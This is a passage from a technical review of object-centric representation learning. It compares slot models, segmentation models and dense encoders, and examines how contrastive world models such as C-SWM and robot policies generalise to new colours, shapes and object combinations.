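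The mFRESA baseline takes an existing slot model that reconstructs images and trains it to also reconstruct DINOv2's features and a classical description of edge directions. It was the best slot model on most benchmarks. With Phi-2, adding the DINOv2 features raised its SugarCrepe score from 72.9% to 75.9%, and adding the edges raised it to 77.3%. Part of the gap between slots and dense features may therefore come from what the slot module has to reconstruct rather than from the use of slots.

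### Segmentation scores and usefulness

Researchers usually rank slot models by how well their masks match the true objects. Dittadi and colleagues (2022) found that, on synthetic scenes, models that separated objects better also predicted object properties better. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues did not find that better separation went with better question answering. On CLEVRTex, the slot model STEVE separated objects poorly but had the second-highest question-answering accuracy among slot models. Accuracy at predicting object properties was a much better guide to question-answering accuracy than object separation was.

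Singh and colleagues found a similar mismatch on photographs. FT-DINOSAUR, Didolkar and colleagues' fine-tuned model, had an average overlap of 34.5% with the true objects, against 27.3% for DINOSAURv2. But with Phi-2 it was less accurate on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs (61.0% against 63.8%). The rank correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.2, though with only four models this is weak evidence of any relationship. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the relatively small COCO dataset may have made the encoder less general.

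They propose a measure that combines the two abilities, called attribution-aware grounded accuracy, or AwGA:

AwGA = (1/N) Σ 1[correct answer] · IoU(M, G)

Here N is the number of questions, and G is the region occupied by the objects needed for the answer. If there are K such objects, M is the combined region of the K slots that most influenced the answer, as measured by gradients. IoU is the same measure of overlap as in the ClevrTex tests. A wrong answer scores 0, and so does a correct answer if M doesn't overlap G. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and the overlap for those answers averages 20%, its AwGA is 14%.

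The best model, mFRESA with Qwen2-7B, answered 71.4% of the questions in this test correctly, but its AwGA was only 15.9%, so the average overlap for its correct answers was about 22%. When the researchers counted all of a model's predicted regions, whether or not their slots had influenced the answer, the average was about 58%. Slots often covered the right objects, but these were often not the slots that most influenced the answer.

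The size of the AwGA score depends on how one measures influence. With Phi-2, a different gradient method lowered mFRESA's score from 13.9% to 9.5%, although the ranking of the models stayed similar (correlation 0.77). The score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model uses the right object.

### Segmentation models as an alternative to slots

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models have largely achieved the original aim of slot learning. These models learn from images with labelled object outlines, and they can outline objects in new kinds of images without retraining. A researcher can then use the outlines to cut out each object and encode it separately.

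On MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model had an average overlap of 29.9% with the true objects. The segmentation model HQES reached 63.8% after training on 151,000 images, none from MOVi-E. Segment Anything (SAM), trained on 11 million images, reached 69.7%.

The researchers then tested whether cutting out objects helps when the background is misleading, such as a land bird in front of the sea. They masked each object, filled the rest of the image with grey, and classified the result with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. They used two methods to choose the mask that showed the main object. The first chose the mask on which an ensemble of classifiers was most certain. The second used the true label and chose the mask for which CLIP gave that label the highest probability.

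| Test | Whole image | HQES mask, chosen without the label | HQES mask, chosen with the label | Slot mask, chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 98.4% |

The figures for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are for the group of images with the lowest accuracy. The best results depend on using the true label to choose a mask, which a real system could not do. This also gives the classifier several chances to be right. On a two-class task, a classifier guessing at random on each of five masks would be right on at least one 97% of the time, and this method would choose that mask.

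Rubinstein and colleagues present the method as a way to test the representations, not as a practical system. On Waterbirds, where the true outlines of the birds are available, using those outlines gave 96.7% accuracy, so the method's 96.0% seems a fair estimate of what good object selection would achieve. Without the label, the gains were smaller on every test, and on ImageNet-9 the masks reduced accuracy. Separating the objects is useful, but the system still has to identify the relevant one.

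Defenders of slot learning can reply that segmentation models need a great deal of supervision. Didolkar and colleagues point out that SAM learned from over a billion labelled masks, while slot models need none. SAM can also output any number of masks. When Didolkar and colleagues limited a smaller version of SAM to a fixed number, it separated objects in COCO much less well than FT-DINOSAUR, scoring 12.1 against 48.8 on the adjusted Rand index. The full SAM scored 44.9, though its masks fitted the objects far better than FT-DINOSAUR's. This reply is weaker for someone who only wants a working system, since trained segmentation models are already available.

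A mask shows where an object is, but the system still needs an encoder to describe the object's properties. If that encoder fails on a blue cube because it has only seen blue balls and red cubes, removing the background will not help. The tests with misleading backgrounds involve familiar objects in new surroundings, so they do not show whether segmentation would help with new combinations of properties in one object. If segmentation scores are a poor guide to how useful slots are, the segmentation models' higher scores alone do not show that these models give better representations.

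### Data scale and diversity

Recombination might also emerge from more data, without slots or segmentation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by training ordinary convolutional networks to classify two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. They varied how many values each property had and how many combinations each value appeared in.

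Even with four times as many images, but no new combinations, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. But each value occurred in only one combination. If every red object is a cube and every cube is red, the network cannot learn from any number of images whether the label "cube" refers to shape or colour. The result shows that more images cannot replace diversity in this extreme case, but not how much they help when diversity is moderate. The MOVi-C results, in which training on 16,000 diverse images worked at least as well as training on 40,000 less diverse ones, are better evidence on that question.

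Training on more combinations did help, and Uselis and colleagues describe three phases. With fewer than about 10% of all combinations in training, the networks' features did not reliably identify even the individual properties. With 25% to 75%, a linear classifier trained on all combinations could read the properties from the features, but the networks' own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, accuracy on most datasets exceeded 90%, and the features were close to a sum of one vector per property value.

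The same paper proves that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier if the features already have this additive form. The experiments show how much data a network may need to learn that form by itself. Covering 75% of the combinations is possible with two properties but soon becomes impossible as more are added.

Large pretrained encoders only partly have the additive form. With two training combinations per value, the best encoder on every dataset exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one property, but no encoder was perfect across all properties and datasets. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and size. All the pretrained encoders did better than a network trained from scratch, and they improved when the predictor was trained on more combinations. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose which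 version of each model to report.

In such tests, the researchers withhold combinations from the predictor but do not know whether the encoder has seen them. To address this, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched CLIP's training data to find test photographs whose objects had each occurred in training but never all together. They counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model detected it. Some combinations that seemed new may therefore have occurred in images whose captions left out an object.

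The task was to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. CLIP models that had trained on between 3 million and 400 million images found the right photograph for new combinations about as often as for familiar ones. Finding the right caption was slightly harder for new combinations. Success depended on how often each object had occurred in training, which the researchers summarised with the geometric mean of the frequencies:

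f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one object occurs in 10,000 training images and another in 100, so the geometric mean is 1,000. Adding 1,000 images of the rare object would raise the mean to about 3,300, but adding 1,000 of the common one would raise it only to about 1,050. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur instead of simply collecting more data.

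The result shows that a dense encoder can handle new groupings of objects without slots, but it does not cover new combinations of properties. A model can find a photograph of a dog and a skateboard by recognising each separately, but to distinguish a red cube and a blue ball from a blue cube and a red ball, it has to connect each colour with the right object. The researchers did not test this and warn that such cases may be harder to predict from frequencies alone.

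## Contrastive world models on unseen objects

The comparisons of slots and dense features used still images, but a world model also has to predict how a scene will change when an agent acts on it. A contrastive world model learns to do this without reconstruction, by distinguishing the true next state from false ones. *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced the standard example with object slots, C-SWM (contrastively trained structured world model). C-SWM predicts almost perfectly in simple scenes with familiar objects. The evidence on unfamiliar objects is much more limited and comes mainly from one short study, which found that the slots stopped matching the objects.

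### One feature map per object

In the 2D Shapes environment, five objects, each with its own combination of shape and colour, stand on a five-by-five grid. At every step, the agent pushes one object one cell up, down, left or right. A push has no effect if another object or the edge of the grid is in the way. C-SWM learns from recorded images and pushes, without labels for the objects' positions.

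A convolutional network, the object extractor, turns the image into five feature maps, one for each object. In 2D Shapes, a map has 25 values between 0 and 1, one per grid cell. After training, each map shows where one particular object is. A second network, the object encoder, converts each map into a slot. In the grid environments, a slot has two numbers that correspond to the object's coordinates, though the learned grid may be rotated or mirrored.

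A graph network predicts how each slot will change. With zⱼ for slot j and aⱼ for the push on its object, it computes

eᵢⱼ = f(zᵢ, zⱼ) and Δzⱼ = g(zⱼ, aⱼ, Σᵢ eᵢⱼ)

Here f and g are small neural networks, and the sum runs over all the other slots. The message eᵢⱼ carries information about slot i to slot j, so the network can account for a neighbour that blocks a push. The predicted next slot is zⱼ + Δzⱼ. The slot of the pushed object receives the direction of the push, and the other four slots receive zeros.

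### The loss for one transition

If training rewarded only accurate predictions, the model could succeed by giving every image the same code. C-SWM therefore also compares the true next state with a false one, which is the code of an image drawn at random from the recorded experience. For K slots, the loss is

L = H + max(0, γ − H̃)

H = (1/K) Σₖ d(zₖ + Δzₖ, z′ₖ) and H̃ = (1/K) Σₖ d(z̃ₖ, z′ₖ)

The slots z′ come from the true next image and the slots z̃ from the false one. H measures the prediction error, and H̃ measures how far the false state is from the true next state. Kipf and colleagues set the margin γ to 1 and d to twice the squared distance.

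Suppose a scene has a red square with the code (0, 0) and a blue triangle with the code (1, 1). The agent pushes the square to the right, and the encoder encodes the next image as (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The graph network predicts (0.4, 0) and (1, 1.1). Each slot is off by 0.1, so the squared distance H is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. In the false state, the square is at (0.5, 0.5) and the triangle at (1, 0.5). Each is 0.5 away from its true next position, so H̃ is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This is 0.5 short of the margin of 1, so the loss is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52.

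Training can reduce this loss by improving the prediction or by moving the codes of different scenes further apart. If the false state had the square at (0.5, 1) instead, H̃ would be 1.25, which exceeds the margin, so the loss would be just the prediction error of 0.02. A model that gave every image the same code would have H = 0 and H̃ = 0, so its loss would be 1.

*The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) examined three changes to how C-SWM samples false states and found a surprisingly large effect on performance. One plausible reason is that a random false state usually has nearly every object in a different place, so the model can tell it from the true state without representing all the objects accurately.

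### Hits at Rank 1

C-SWM has no decoder, so researchers cannot compare its predictions with real images. They usually test it with a ranking measure called Hits at Rank 1. The model encodes a starting image and predicts the code after a series of actions. It also encodes the true final image and many reference images from other moments. The prediction counts as a hit if it is closer to the code of the true image than any reference code is. A related measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages one divided by the prediction's rank, so second place counts as 0.5.

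The table shows Hits at Rank 1 from the original tests. 3D Blocks follows the same rules as 2D Shapes, but its images show the blocks in perspective, and the blocks can partly hide one another. In the 3-body environment, three bodies move under gravity and there are no actions.

| Model and environment | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SWM, 2D Shapes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| C-SWM, 3D Blocks | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
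| C-SWM, 3-body | 100% | 97.2% | 75.5% |
| C-SWM without messages between slots, 2D Shapes | 99.9% | 97.4% | 89.7% |
| C-SWM with one code for the whole scene, 2D Shapes | 54.5% | 34.4% | 24.1% |
| World model trained by reconstruction, 2D Shapes | 98.7% | 36.1% | 6.5% |

Kipf and colleagues describe these results as generalisation to unseen scenes, which on the grids means new arrangements of the same five objects. There are about 6.4 million possible arrangements, and the training data had 100,000 steps, so most test scenes were new. But every object in them had the same colour and shape as in training.

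### How the feature maps depend on appearance

Much of C-SWM should work the same way whatever an object looks like. The object encoder and the graph network use the same weights for every slot, and in the grid environments the slots describe only positions. When Kipf and colleagues plotted the codes for 3D Blocks, the codes formed nearly identical grids for all the objects. If the model assigned an object in a new colour to a slot as usual, the graph network should predict its movements as well as those of any other object.

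The difficult step is the first, where the extractor has to assign the object to a map. The push on a given object always goes to the same slot, so the third map, for example, has to detect the third object wherever it is, using only the object's colour and shape. In Slot Attention, by contrast, any slot can take any object.

Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that their extractor relies on distinct visual features and cannot separate identical objects. This affected their results on Atari games, where several objects can look the same. In Pong, C-SWM did better with one slot than with three or five.

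A new colour could make one object's movement change another object's slot. As a simplified example, suppose one map responds to red light and another to blue, which is enough to separate a red square from a blue triangle. If the triangle turns purple, both maps respond to it. The square's map now has two bright cells, and the object encoder, which was trained only on maps with one, must convert them into a single position. When the agent pushes the triangle, both maps change, and so do both slots.

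### Tests with new colours, shapes and pairings

Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization properties of contrastive world models*, trained C-SWM on 2D Shapes, 3D Blocks and the 3-body environment, then changed the objects in the test images. They used three kinds of change:

- **Extrapolation:** an object has a colour or a shape that never occurred in training. (This use of the term is broader than the usual one, which does not apply to shapes.)
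- **New conjunction:** an object has a new pairing of colour and shape.
- **New dimension:** the training objects differ only in colour or only in shape, and the test objects differ in both.

The experiments also varied how many objects had changed. On unaltered 2D Shapes images, each feature map corresponded to one object and the predictions were perfect. Every kind of change reduced Hits at Rank 1. With one altered object, predictions were close to normal one step ahead but considerably worse after five and ten steps. Altering more objects lowered the scores further. The model also failed to generalise on 3D Blocks and in the 3-body environment.

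To find the cause, Ramakrishnan and colleagues inspected the feature maps and the predicted changes to the slots. With altered objects, a single map responded to several objects at once. When the agent pushed one object, the model updated several slots instead of one. They conclude that the extractor no longer separates the objects, so the graph network cannot identify which slot to update.

This explanation fits how C-SWM works. Since the slots on the grids contain only positions, a new colour would not affect a graph network that received the right positions. But the researchers did not test this directly, which they could have done by giving the graph network the true positions of the altered objects. They judged the separation of objects by eye, from a few maps and plots, without calculating a disentanglement score. They present their scores only in plots, so the size of the drop is hard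 to compare with other results.

The test of new conjunctions is also less clear than the withheld-combination tests on still images. The paper requires only that either the shape or the colour occurred in training, so the other may have been new. Even if both were familiar, five fixed objects provide only five pairings of shape and colour. If each colour occurs with only one shape, a map could respond to either property, the same ambiguity that caused ordinary image classifiers to fail.

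Ramakrishnan and colleagues say their findings challenge the idea that contrastive learning of object-centric world models helps with out-of-distribution generalisation. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they tested only one contrastive model, which assigns objects to slots by appearance, and only in simple synthetic scenes. They acknowledge that their range of models and datasets was limited. They also cite the robot-image study as evidence that disentanglement predicts out-of-distribution performance, but in that study the link was clear only when the encoder had already been trained on the test colours.

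### Ranking scores when the encoder fails

Hits at Rank 1 uses the model's own encoding of the true final image as the target. The score therefore measures whether the prediction agrees with the encoder, which may be wrong.

Suppose that, in 2D Shapes, the extractor does not respond to one recoloured object. That object's slot then carries no information, but the other four slots still identify the scene. Four objects have 303,600 possible arrangements, so with 10,000 random reference states, the number of test episodes in the original study, another state would match all four positions only about 3% of the time. The prediction can therefore still rank first without any information about the recoloured object.

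The failure becomes visible when the agent pushes the recoloured object. The graph network then shifts the object's slot, but the encoder's code for that slot stays the same, so the prediction no longer matches its target. If the agent picks one of the five objects at random at each step, it pushes the recoloured one at least once in 20% of one-step tests, 67% of five-step tests and 89% of ten-step tests. With three altered objects, it pushes one of them in 60% of one-step tests.

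This could explain much of the pattern that Ramakrishnan and colleagues found on the grids. Most one-step tests did not involve pushing the altered object, so a nearly normal score on them does not show that the model could predict that object's movement. A fairer test would count only the steps on which the agent pushes an altered object. The same calculation does not apply to the 3-body environment, where every body moves at every step and affects the others.

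An encoder can also make mistakes that do not lower the score. If it reliably treats a green square as the missing blue triangle, the prediction and the target will agree, and the score will stay high. In the most extreme case, the encoder gives every image the same code. All the reference states are then equally close to the prediction, and the score depends on how the researchers count ties. Kipf and colleagues excluded one training run of a competing model from their results because its codes had collapsed to a single point.

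Park, Biza and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, found a partial failure of this kind. They trained contrastive world models on images of a teapot that could rotate in three dimensions. One model picked out the true state 93.9% of the time, even though the false states were chosen to be close to it. They then turned the teapot through a full circle in 30 steps, around one axis at a time, and checked whether the model could tell the steps apart. It succeeded for 86.7% of the steps around one axis, 60% around another and only 6.7% around the third. The model had almost completely ignored one of the three rotations, which was hard to see from its 93.9% ranking score.

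### New groups of familiar objects and new actions

Fixed feature maps are less of a problem when every test object is familiar and only the grouping is new. In *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022) tested this case with a library of up to 30 objects, five of which appear in each scene. They trained on 100 scenes that together included every object in the library, then tested on groups of objects that never occurred together in training.

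"Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling" compared a version of C-SWM with one map for every object in the library with a version that had only five, one for each object in view. It also introduced HOWM, a model that finds objects with Slot Attention and learns which action controls which slot. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank after five steps, as a percentage.

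| Model | Library of 5 | Library of 10 | Library of 20 | Library of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-SWM, one map per library object | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | Out of memory |
| C-SWM, five maps | 99.9 | 43.7 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| HOWM | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 81.8 |

A library of five allows only one group, so the first column does not test new groups. In the other columns, C-SWM generalised perfectly when each object had its own map, because a new group activates a different set of maps. However, memory use grows with the library and exceeded the 10-gigabyte limit at 30 objects. With only five maps, the model scored 100% on the training scenes but had apparently memorised which action belonged to which slot in each scene.

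HOWM needs less memory and does not reserve a slot for each object, but its predictions are less accurate. They were even less accurate when the objects were cars that moved relative to the direction they faced. With 20 cars in the library, HOWM scored 65.3, compared with 99.8 for C-SWM with a map for each car.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish new groups from new objects and study only the former. Their perfect version of C-SWM has no map for an object outside the library, so it does not solve the failures with new colours and shapes. Even the performance of object-oriented world models on unseen combinations of objects is relatively understudied, according to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026).

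Park and colleagues kept the objects the same and withheld actions instead. In 2D Shapes, they trained contrastive models only on upward pushes, then tested them on pushes in all four directions. After ten steps, an ordinary model scored 2.8% on Hits at Rank 1. A model with rotational symmetry built into its graph network scored 100%, because a leftward push is equivalent to an upward push in a rotated scene. On 3D Blocks, where training left out only leftward pushes, the ordinary model scored 52.3% and the symmetric model 99.9%.

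Built-in symmetry gave only a small advantage on a simulated robot arm. It also requires knowing the right symmetry in advance. Rotating a scene turns a push in one direction into a push in another, but no comparable rule turns a red square into an object of an unknown shape.

### Objects supplied by bounding boxes

*Factored World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Biza, Kipf and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of assigning objects to maps by giving the model a cropped image of each object and the coordinates of its bounding box. An object detector could supply these boxes, but in simulation the researchers took them from the simulator. The model uses several graph network layers to predict what happens when a robot arm picks up or places a block, and is trained with a contrastive loss much like C-SWM's.

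The researchers trained the model on some structures and tested it on others. In the Cubes environment, for example, they trained it on building a stack of four cubes and tested it on walls and stairs. They used a harder version of Hits at Rank 1, in which the model had to distinguish a correct series of actions from ten slightly altered ones. They also trained a separate network to read the blocks' positions from the predicted codes, which gives an error in centimetres that can be compared with the cubes' width of 3 cm.

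| Environment and model | Position error, training structures | Position error, new structures | Hits, training structures | Hits, new structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, full model | 1.27 cm | 1.05 cm | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Cubes, box coordinates only | 1.27 cm | 1.20 cm | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Cubes, C-SWM | 11.39 cm | 9.15 cm | 0% | 0% |
| Shapes, full model | 0.51 cm | 0.68 cm | 93.2% | 93.1% |
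| Shapes, box coordinates only | 0.50 cm | 0.64 cm | 85.8% | 87.9% |

The full model's performance barely dropped on new structures, which supports the idea that the graph network can generalise when something else has already separated the objects. But the blocks were familiar, and the model predicted positions about as well from the box coordinates alone. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reasonably object that a test does not thoroughly assess a world model's generalisation if the input is already divided into objects.

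C-SWM failed on Cubes even without a distribution shift. To help it, Biza and colleagues gave each cube a different colour and sent each action only to the slots of objects that had moved, but its feature maps still failed to separate the cubes and seemed to encode only whether the robot was holding something. The near-perfect separation on the original grids therefore does not carry over even to fairly simple robot scenes, where it would be hard to test the effect of altered objects.

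These experiments also show that a model with a high ranking score can still be poor for planning. When the robot planned with a single model, it completed the training structure in Cubes in 35% of attempts and the new ones in 23.8%, although the model's ranking score was 99.4% in both cases. The planner considered 10,000 possible actions at each step and often chose one whose outcome the model had wrongly predicted to be good. Averaging across 20 models raised the success rates to 95% and 75%.

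### Contrastive models without slots

A contrastive world model does not have to use slots. *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024) compared the slot-based C-SWM with a model that has a single code for the whole scene, on five datasets ranging from simple blocks to realistic simulations of colliding objects. The model without slots did as well as C-SWM or better on all five.

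Kipf and colleagues had found the opposite on 2D Shapes, where removing the slots cut the ten-step score from 99.9% to 24.1%. The two studies used different encoders and mostly different datasets, and Saanum and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with more training data. Slots may therefore help mainly when data are scarce or the encoder is small, but neither study isolates the cause.

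Saanum and colleagues also measured how well a code separates objects. They encoded two images that differed in only one object and calculated the absolute change in each dimension of the code. They then used a linear classifier to identify the object from these changes. For the contrastive model without slots, classification accuracy approached 100% on the two simplest datasets and was about 70% on the other three. For a contrastive model trained on single images, without predicting the next state, accuracy was close to chance.

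A high score is possible even when objects share dimensions. Suppose moving one object changes the first dimension by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, while moving another changes them by 0.9 and 0.1. A classifier can easily tell the two apart, although both objects affect both dimensions. Saanum and colleagues suggest this overlap may be useful. In their model, the same action caused more similar changes across different objects than it did in C-SWM, which might help the model apply what it learned about one object to another.

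This test of C-SWM is later and broader than the original, but it covers new arrangements and movements rather than new colours or shapes. In four of the five datasets, the objects stay the same. In the fifth, they vary from video to video, but the test videos come from the same distribution as the training videos. The separability score could provide the measurement missing from the tests with altered objects. Researchers could train the classifier on familiar objects, recolour one, and check whether the classifier still identifies it when it moves.

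*ReCoRe*, by Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, aims to make a world model ignore changes in appearance. The model is for a robot that has to reach a given point in a house. Its contrastive loss compares images rather than predicted states. The encoder must give similar codes to two altered copies of an image, for example with different colours or blur, and different codes to other images. The model also learns to predict depth, the distance to each visible surface. The researchers trained it in five simulated homes and tested it in three others with new textures on the objects.

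| System | Successful attempts in new homes |
|---|---|
| ReCoRe | 59.7% |
| ReCoRe without depth prediction | 0.8% |
| ReCoRe with image reconstruction instead of depth prediction | 19.2% |
| ReCoRe without the contrastive loss, trained on altered images | 22.1% |
| DreamerV2, trained by reconstruction | 1.5% |
| DreamerV2 with a large pretrained encoder | 50.0% |

The contrastive loss helped only when combined with depth prediction, because the codes collapsed without it. Depth suits this task because the shape of a room stays the same when its wallpaper changes. C-SWM could not use the same solution directly, because an encoder that learned to ignore colour would discard one of the two properties that C-SWM uses to assign objects to their maps.

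Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, also trained a world model without slots using a contrastive loss, and tested it on three simulated control tasks. The model has to recognise small patches of a future image from the current state and the planned actions. With a plain background, it did about as well as Dreamer, which learns by reconstruction. It did much better than Dreamer when real videos played in the background, probably because Dreamer used its capacity to reconstruct the videos. But Li tested the agents in the same settings they were trained in, so the results are evidence that the method can ignore distractions, but not that it can handle objects absent from training.

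## World models and policies in changed environments

Most tests of contrastive world models measured predictions, but an agent also has to act on what it predicts. Its policy is the network that chooses the next action from the current observation. Control is a harder test of a representation than predicting an object's properties, partly because errors accumulate over many steps. A policy that makes a mistake on 1% of images will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time if any mistake ruins the attempt.

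A policy also affects which images it receives next. If a robot pushes a cube slightly off course, the next image shows the cube in a place it rarely reaches in successful attempts. The policy has had less training there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, the training data also change as the policy changes. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, cite these changing data and the rarity of rewards as reasons why representations often behave differently in reinforcement learning.

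In some ways, however, control tolerates more error, because a policy receives a new image after each action and can correct earlier mistakes. It also may not need exact information. For example, a robot finger can touch a cube without knowing the cube's precise rotation.

### Disentangled codes for a robot finger

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested whether disentanglement helps policies transfer, using the robot finger and cube from the earlier image study. They trained 240 VAEs on the simulated images, half without supervision and half on image pairs. They froze the encoders and trained policies on the ten-dimensional codes. Each policy also received the finger's joint angles and velocities directly, so the code mainly had to supply information about the cube.

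In the reaching task, the finger had to touch a cube at a random position. In the pushing task, it had to push the cube to a given place. The researchers trained 20 reaching policies for each of the 240 encoders and 10 pushing policies for each of 96 encoders. They then repeated all the training with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies. Learning to reach took about 1,000 times as much computation as learning to predict the factors, and learning to push took about ten times as much as learning to reach.

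The encoders had trained on eight cube colours, but the policies trained on only four of them. The researchers tested the policies on colours that were new only to the policy, on colours that were also new to the encoder, and on the real robot. For reaching, they also replaced the cube with a sphere.

Nearly all the policies learned their tasks, but disentanglement was a poor predictor of which would transfer. For reaching, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success when the colours were new only to the policy. When the colours were also new to the encoder, there was no correlation. The weak correlation disappeared when the researchers used the fairness study's nearest-neighbour adjustment to compare encoders whose codes allowed similarly accurate factor predictions. The first-layer penalty could have helped policies ignore irrelevant dimensions, such as the one for colour.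 It improved transfer, but with no clear link to disentanglement.

This result is less favourable than the one for factor prediction on the same robot images. But these policies were neural networks, and the benefit in factor prediction was only mild for neural networks.

Träuble and colleagues found a better predictor of transfer that takes little compute. They trained small networks to predict the factors from each code, then measured the networks' errors on images with the same kind of shift. Encoders with low errors tended to produce policies that transferred well, mainly because the predictions of the cube's position and rotation stayed accurate. Reconstruction error on familiar images was informative only while the encoder remained in distribution. A developer with a few labelled images from the new conditions can therefore compare encoders before training policies, which takes much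 more compute.

The reaching policies also worked well with the sphere. Every policy got within 5 cm of it on average when it had the colours used in policy training, and almost 70% did when its colour was also new to the encoder. However, reaching requires only the object's position, so an encoder that represented the sphere as a cube in the right place would still be sufficient.

Träuble and colleagues tested 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, without further training. Many performed well, especially those whose encoders had trained on noisy images. The factor-prediction test on real photographs again helped to identify good encoders, and the researchers used it to select 50 policies to test with green and blue cubes. About 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, but because these policies were selected, the figure does not describe typical policies.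 The evidence for pushing is a set of recorded attempts in which selected policies moved the cube to its goal.

### Slots in tasks that compare objects

The robot scenes contained only one object besides the finger, so they could not show whether slots help a policy. Yoon and colleagues tested this in simple two-dimensional scenes, where the agent is a red circle that moves in four directions. In the goal task, it must reach a blue square without touching other objects, and in the interaction task, it must push the square into a marked area. In the two comparison tasks, it must find the odd one out, which is the only object without a duplicate in one task and the only object with a particular colour or shape in the other. The correct object changes between episodes, so the agent has to compare all the objects.

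The researchers trained the encoders on a million random scenes, froze them, and trained each policy for two million steps. The table shows success rates under the training conditions. SLATE is a slot model with a transformer decoder.

| Input to the policy | Goal | Interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | 97.4% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
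| Convolutional network trained with the policy | 98.7% | 78.4% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| Pretrained patch vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| VAE | 67.4% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Slot Attention | 98.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| SLATE | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |

In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, slots were far better than the other learned representations in the comparison tasks, but an ordinary network did just as well in the other two tasks. With four objects to choose from, guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Slot Attention failed completely at pushing objects. Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE's decoder makes its slots easier for a transformer-based policy to use. A larger Slot Attention model improved from 4.7% to 27.3% when they changed how the policy combined the slots.

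The SLATE policies still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the comparison tasks when the number of objects rose from four to six. They did much worse with new colours and shapes. They were trained on two colours and two shapes, and the researchers then replaced one or both values. These are the success rates for property comparison.

| Change | Input to the policy | No new values | One new value | Two new values |
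|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | SLATE | 92.7% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Colour | True object properties | 94.3% | 66.3% | 29.3% |
| Shape | SLATE | 92.7% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| Shape | True object properties | 94.3% | 48.0% | 15.3% |

Policies using SLATE mostly did better than policies given the true properties, but partly because of how those properties were encoded. Each colour was listed as a number, such as 5 for pink, which the policy had not seen in training. In the goal task, where only the distractors changed colour, almost all policies with high success rates kept them, whether or not they used slots. Changing something the policy can ignore is therefore a weak test of the representation.

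Much of the failure came from the policy, not the encoder. Training the encoder on the new shapes beforehand raised success with two new shapes only from 52.7% to 66.3%, and doing the same for colours brought no gain. In another experiment, the policy trained on colours and shapes that were all new to the encoder, and SLATE succeeded in 96.3% of object comparisons and 90.0% of property comparisons. Its slots for unfamiliar objects contained usable information, but a policy had to be trained on those objects to use it.

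### Robot arms and unfamiliar distractors

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, trained policies to imitate expert demonstrations instead of learning from rewards. A simulated robot arm had to move a red cube on a table with other objects, called distractors. The policy received either slots from SAVi, a version of Slot Attention for video, or the output of a pretrained encoder that describes the whole image at once. The two encoders of this kind were DINO and R3M, which was designed for robots and trained on videos of people.

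| Test conditions | R3M, pushing the cube | SAVi, pushing the cube | SAVi, picking up the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 88% | 69% | 56% |
| New distractor colours | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| New background colours | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| New distractor sizes | 76% | 56% | 51% |

DINO failed at every task, R3M never completed the picking task, and no model could place the cube in a bin. A policy that fails under training conditions provides no evidence about generalisation, so only the pushing task allows a comparison. On that task, new distractor colours reduced R3M's success rate by 62 percentage points and SAVi's by only 14, as would be expected if slots kept the red cube separate from the other objects. But R3M still succeeded more often than SAVi under the other two shifts, and new distractor sizes reduced both models' success rates by about the same amount.

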